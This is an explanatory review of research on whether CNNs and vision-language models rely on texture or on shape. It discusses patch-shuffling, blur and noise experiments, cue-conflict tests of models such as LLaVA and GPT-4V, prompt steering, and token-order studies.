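Matching the damage is sensible, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the distortions. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which removes more texture and weakens edges, and replaced shuffling with warping, which creates no seams. Even at a single pair of settings with no matching, four of their five CNNs lost more from blur than from warping. The ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% under blur and 72% under warping. The new distortions may therefore account for much of the reversal.

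Jiang and colleagues fitted the separating combinations, with up to 512 components, to the same 800 clean pictures on which they measured clean separability. With so many components and so few pictures, the clean score on this scale is probably too high, and a distortion that only shifts the features may look as if it destroyed class information. Three alternative measures gave broadly similar trends, but all use the same kind of hand-designed features, and a network may find information that those features miss. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the distortions, models, dataset and features they used.

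### Local shape and texture under one set of words

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2018 that "object textures are more important than global object shapes" to CNNs. Their definition of texture includes small repeated forms, which Burgert and colleagues count as local shape.

Burgert and colleagues' class-by-class results show this overlap. Classes whose recognition depended unusually little on local shape included corn, bookstall, zebra, spider's web and stone wall. Many of these pictures consist of repeated forms, so a shuffled copy has much the same statistics as the original. The network may well be using the outlines of kernels, books or stones, but those forms repeat across the picture, so they count as texture under the 2018 definition.

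Texture and local shape overlap only partially. A face has two eyes in particular places, and a single wheel rim does not have uniform statistics, so both are local shapes under either definition. Kim and colleagues also define texture as a pattern that repeats at several scales.

The two papers agree on much if we describe the findings by size instead. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the picture was shuffled in nine pieces and 28% when it was shuffled in 36, so it depends much more on what lies inside regions of a few dozen pixels than on how those regions fit together. This is close to Geirhos and colleagues' proposal, which set texture against global shape. Their cue-conflict result is also compatible with Burgert and colleagues' scores, because a network can follow one cue when cues conflict and still classify images without it.

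Researchers still dispute which information inside those small regions the networks use. It could be the contours of parts, as Burgert and colleagues believe, or the surface pattern between the contours. Burgert and colleagues ran relevant tests, removing two cues at once, on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and then on each set of photographs. Accuracy was highest with smoothing and greyscale, which leave mainly shape; lower with shuffling and greyscale, which leave mainly texture; and almost zero with shuffling and smoothing, which they describe as leaving only colour.

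They take this as support for their ranking, but the last combination also fits the other view. On a coarse grid, a smoothed tile should still contain the main contours of an eye or a wheel, because the bilateral filter keeps strong edges. If those contours were enough for the network, smoothing a shuffled picture should have reduced performance only slightly. The severe loss suggests that the network needs the fine detail inside the tiles once the layout is gone. It could also mean that the two distortions together make a picture too strange to classify, or that the filter erases the smaller contours along with the fur. Distinguishing these possibilities would require pictures whose parts keep their contours but lose their surface pattern, with the seams and the strength of the smoothing held constant.

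## Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in text. Most VLMs combine an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, with a large language model. A small network called the projector turns the encoder's output into tokens, which the language model processes along with the question. An ordinary classifier scores every class, and the researcher takes the highest score. With a VLM, the researcher has to ask a question, so the result can also depend on the wording, any list of allowed answers and the language model's biases.

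Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues carried out the main study of texture and shape in VLMs, *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased* (2024), and published a revised version as *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025). They tested 23 VLMs, including GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and several versions of the open model LLaVA, on the cue-conflict images. Newer models have since replaced all 23.

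### Asking a question or asking for a caption

In the question-answering test, the researchers asked "Which option best describes the image?", listed the 16 categories, lettered A to P, and told the model to reply with a letter. Nineteen of the 23 models followed this instruction. In the captioning test, they asked for a short description, and a separate text model matched it to the closest of the 16 category names.

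Rewording a neutral question had little effect. The shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B was 59.2% with the original wording and between 59.4% and 60.2% with four alternatives. The options were always in the same order, and a VLM may choose certain letters more often than others. Each category supplies the shape in 75 images and the texture in 75 others, so a tendency to answer "A" would move shape bias towards 50% and could not create a preference for shape or texture.

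Captioning avoids giving the model a list of answers, but on average 32% of captions, and 60% of GPT-4V's, named none of the 16 objects. The text model still assigned each of these captions to a category. Excluding them raised GPT-4V's shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9% and the share of its captions that matched either cue from 53% to 93%.

The language model might also answer from the question alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested this on a different benchmark by withholding the images, and the accuracy of six open models fell to about 1–9%. In the cue-conflict test, the question gives no hint about the picture, so a model that ignored the picture would match one of the two cues in about 2 of 16 answers, or 12.5%. The VLMs averaged 78.9%, so they were clearly using the images.

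### Comparison with the image encoders

Most of the encoders were versions of CLIP, which can classify pictures without a language model. It compares its vector for the picture with its vectors for the 16 category names and picks the category whose vector is closest. The table compares the shape bias of some VLMs with that of their encoders alone.

| Model | Encoder alone | Question answering | Captioning |
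|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | 59.8% | 64.1% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.8% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 59.8% | 56.0% | 66.2% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 66.4% | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| Emu2-Chat | 62.5% | 52.9% | 59.6% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | – | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4V | – | 47.9% | 53.6% |

Almost all the VLMs chose the shape more often than the texture, though far less often than people did. In 2024 the researchers concluded that VLMs are often more shape-biased than their encoders, but their question-answering results give little support for this. Of the 11 VLMs compared with their encoders, five had a higher shape bias and six a lower one, and the average change was close to zero. Only four changes were statistically significant, two in each direction. The captioning results support the claim better, with ten of the 11 VLMs scoring above their encoders, but by only about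 2 points on average.

The preference for shape comes mostly from the encoder. A CLIP encoder built on ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only about 21%, and when a transformer-based CLIP was retrained to label ImageNet photographs, its shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. These VLMs' high scores seem to come from a transformer trained on captions. In the one case the researchers could check, training the language model hardly changed the shape bias. LLaVA v1.5 had a captioning shape bias of 61.8% when only the projector had been trained and 61.4% after the language model was trained too.

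### Steering with prompts

People in the original cue-conflict experiment still gave many shape answers when told to report the texture. Researchers gave VLMs similar instructions, asking them to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture". Asking for the shape barely changed the models' shape bias, probably because they already favoured shape. Asking for the texture lowered it more. Neither instruction had much effect on how often the answers matched one of the two cues.

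A second language model then wrote prompts, received the score for each one, and was asked for a better one. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most effective prompts lowered shape bias to 49% or raised it to 72%, compared with 68.3% under the neutral question. The search used the same images as the final test, so these prompts might work less well on other images.

The encoders in these models process the image without seeing the question, so the language model receives the same image tokens whatever the prompt. Prompts can therefore change the answer only because the tokens carry information about both shape and texture. The models' confidence does not reflect this. The three VLMs that the researchers examined assigned nearly all their confidence to a single option, and LLaVA-NeXT 7B's second choice usually matched neither cue. The researchers conclude that the language model effectively discards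 the other cue. But a texture prompt can often recover it, so the neutral question may instead lead the language model to ignore it.

More recent work shows that prompts work for some cues and fail for others. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven kinds of cue conflict, with the answer options shuffled. None sets texture against shape. The closest combines the low spatial frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, so the coarse pattern of light and dark shows one object and the fine detail shows another.

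In the four models with detailed results, prompts that named the left or right object, or a word printed over the picture, made the models choose it at least 98% of the time. Prompts naming the coarse pattern worked only 57% to 68% of the time, and those naming the fine detail 48% to 67%. Several of the cues that prompts failed to select reliably were hard to read from the image tokens with a linear classifier, so the language model may have received little information about them. The researchers therefore trained extra tokens and added them to the picture's patches inside the frozen encoder. With these tokens, the models chose the intended cue 87% to 99% of the time in the frequency and foreground-background conflicts, where prompts had reached at most 68% on the same models.

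### Shuffling and noise on cue-conflict images

In the 2024 study, changing the image affected shape bias much more than changing the prompt did. The researchers shuffled patches of cue-conflict images 224 pixels wide and reported the strongest effect at "28 × 28 patches". The patch sizes on their plot are 224, 112, 56 and 28, where 224 is the whole image, so "28 × 28" is the size of each patch in pixels, not the number of patches, and the image is divided into an 8 × 8 grid.

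They also added Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each colour value of each pixel, and clipped the results to the range 0 to 1. At a variance of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.71, so nearly half of mid-grey values end up at exactly 0 or 1. Noise this strong hides fine surface detail but leaves longer contours and large areas of light and dark partly visible.

Shape accuracy is the share of all answers that match the shape, and texture accuracy is the share that match the texture. The researchers plot both but don't state the values for distorted pictures. They do report that the combined accuracy never fell below 48.6% in these tests, and the ranges in the table are calculated from that minimum and the shape bias.

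| Model and picture | Shape bias | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, unchanged | 59.2% | 48.9% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, 28-pixel tiles | 8.4% | 4–8% | 45–92% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, noise (variance 0.5) | 89.5% | 43–90% | 5–11% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1, unchanged | 68.3% | 61.0% | 28.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1, 28-pixel tiles | 6.1% | 3–6% | 46–94% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1, noise (variance 0.3) | 91.7% | 45–92% | 4–8% |

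Patch-shuffling nearly eliminated shape answers and increased texture answers by at least 11 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 17 for InternVL-Chat. The models therefore often switched to texture answers when they could no longer recognise the shape. Noise cut texture accuracy by at least two thirds in both models, but the ranges are too wide to show whether shape accuracy rose or fell.

According to the researchers, the distortion at first raises accuracy on one cue and lowers it on the other. Beyond some point, it destroys one cue completely, and they no longer count this as steering. They do not give the tile width or noise level where this happens. The worst setting lowered combined accuracy by at least 34 points, but accuracy did not approach the 12.5% expected from guessing.

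### What the distorted scores measure

Shuffling the patches of an ordinary photograph tests what information a network needs to classify it, because only one label is correct. A cue-conflict image has two acceptable labels, one for shape and one for texture, and shuffling removes most of the evidence for the shape label. The shape-bias ratio therefore falls even though the network has not changed. LLaVA-NeXT's shape bias of 8.4% on shuffled images mainly reflects the shuffling, not an increase in the model's texture bias. The ratio can also fall when shape answers disappear without any increase in texture answers.

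The results are more useful as a check on the distortions, because they confirm that an 8 × 8 shuffle removes the shape from these images while leaving a texture that both VLMs can still recognise. Token alignment may be part of the reason. LLaVA-NeXT's encoder takes 336-pixel pictures and cuts them into 14-pixel tokens. If preprocessing simply enlarges the 224-pixel picture to that size, each 28-pixel tile becomes 42 pixels wide, exactly three tokens, and no seam cuts through a token. The same shuffle could damage the texture more for a CNN.

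Changing the prompt gives better evidence about the model itself than changing the picture, because the model sees the same picture each time. But prompts reveal only the cues that the model can be told to use. They varied the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 from 49% to 72%, a much narrower range than the 6% to 92% produced by changing the picture.

### Shuffling the tokens

Some researchers shuffle the image tokens inside the model rather than the picture itself. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly reordered the 576 tokens that LLaVA 1.5 7B's encoder and projector produce for a picture before passing them to the language model. They measured accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures.

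| Questions | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 78.2% | 77.35% |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 87.3% | 87.10% |
| GQA, objects and their relations | 61.36% | 58.62% |
| CV-Bench 2D, spatial questions | 56.59% | 56.26% |

The losses were tiny, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the language model treats a picture largely as an unordered collection of tokens. The VLM as a whole may still use layout, because the encoder has already processed the intact picture. The token for a cat's ear may therefore encode that it belongs to a cat, and where the ear was. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that some encoders add position embeddings before their first layer, so even a blank picture produces tokens that differ from place to place. That position information may survive a later shuffle.

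The benchmarks also require little use of layout. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with fewer tokens, accuracy fell by at most 8.5% on the three benchmarks they report, even with all 576 tokens averaged into one. Patch order matters more for some tasks. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) tested language models on questions about three-dimensional scenes and found that the standard patch order gave better results than random orders.

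*SDCD* (2026) shuffles patches of the picture and asks models yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is "no". Removing the global structure in this way often raised the models' confidence in the wrong answer, "yes". The study attributes this to the encoder relying on local texture, but it might have other causes, such as the language model tending to answer "yes" when the picture is unclear.

### What is missing for the newest models

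No study covered here has tested the strongest models of late 2026 on texture-shape conflicts or asked them to name the objects in shuffled pictures. The nearest test is *JigShape* (2026), which gave five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.2, 250 jigsaw puzzles at each grid size. All five performed at chance on 12 × 12 grids, placing fewer than 1% of the pieces correctly. A model could fail this test and still recognise the object in the pieces, because reassembling 144 tiles is a different task from naming what they show.
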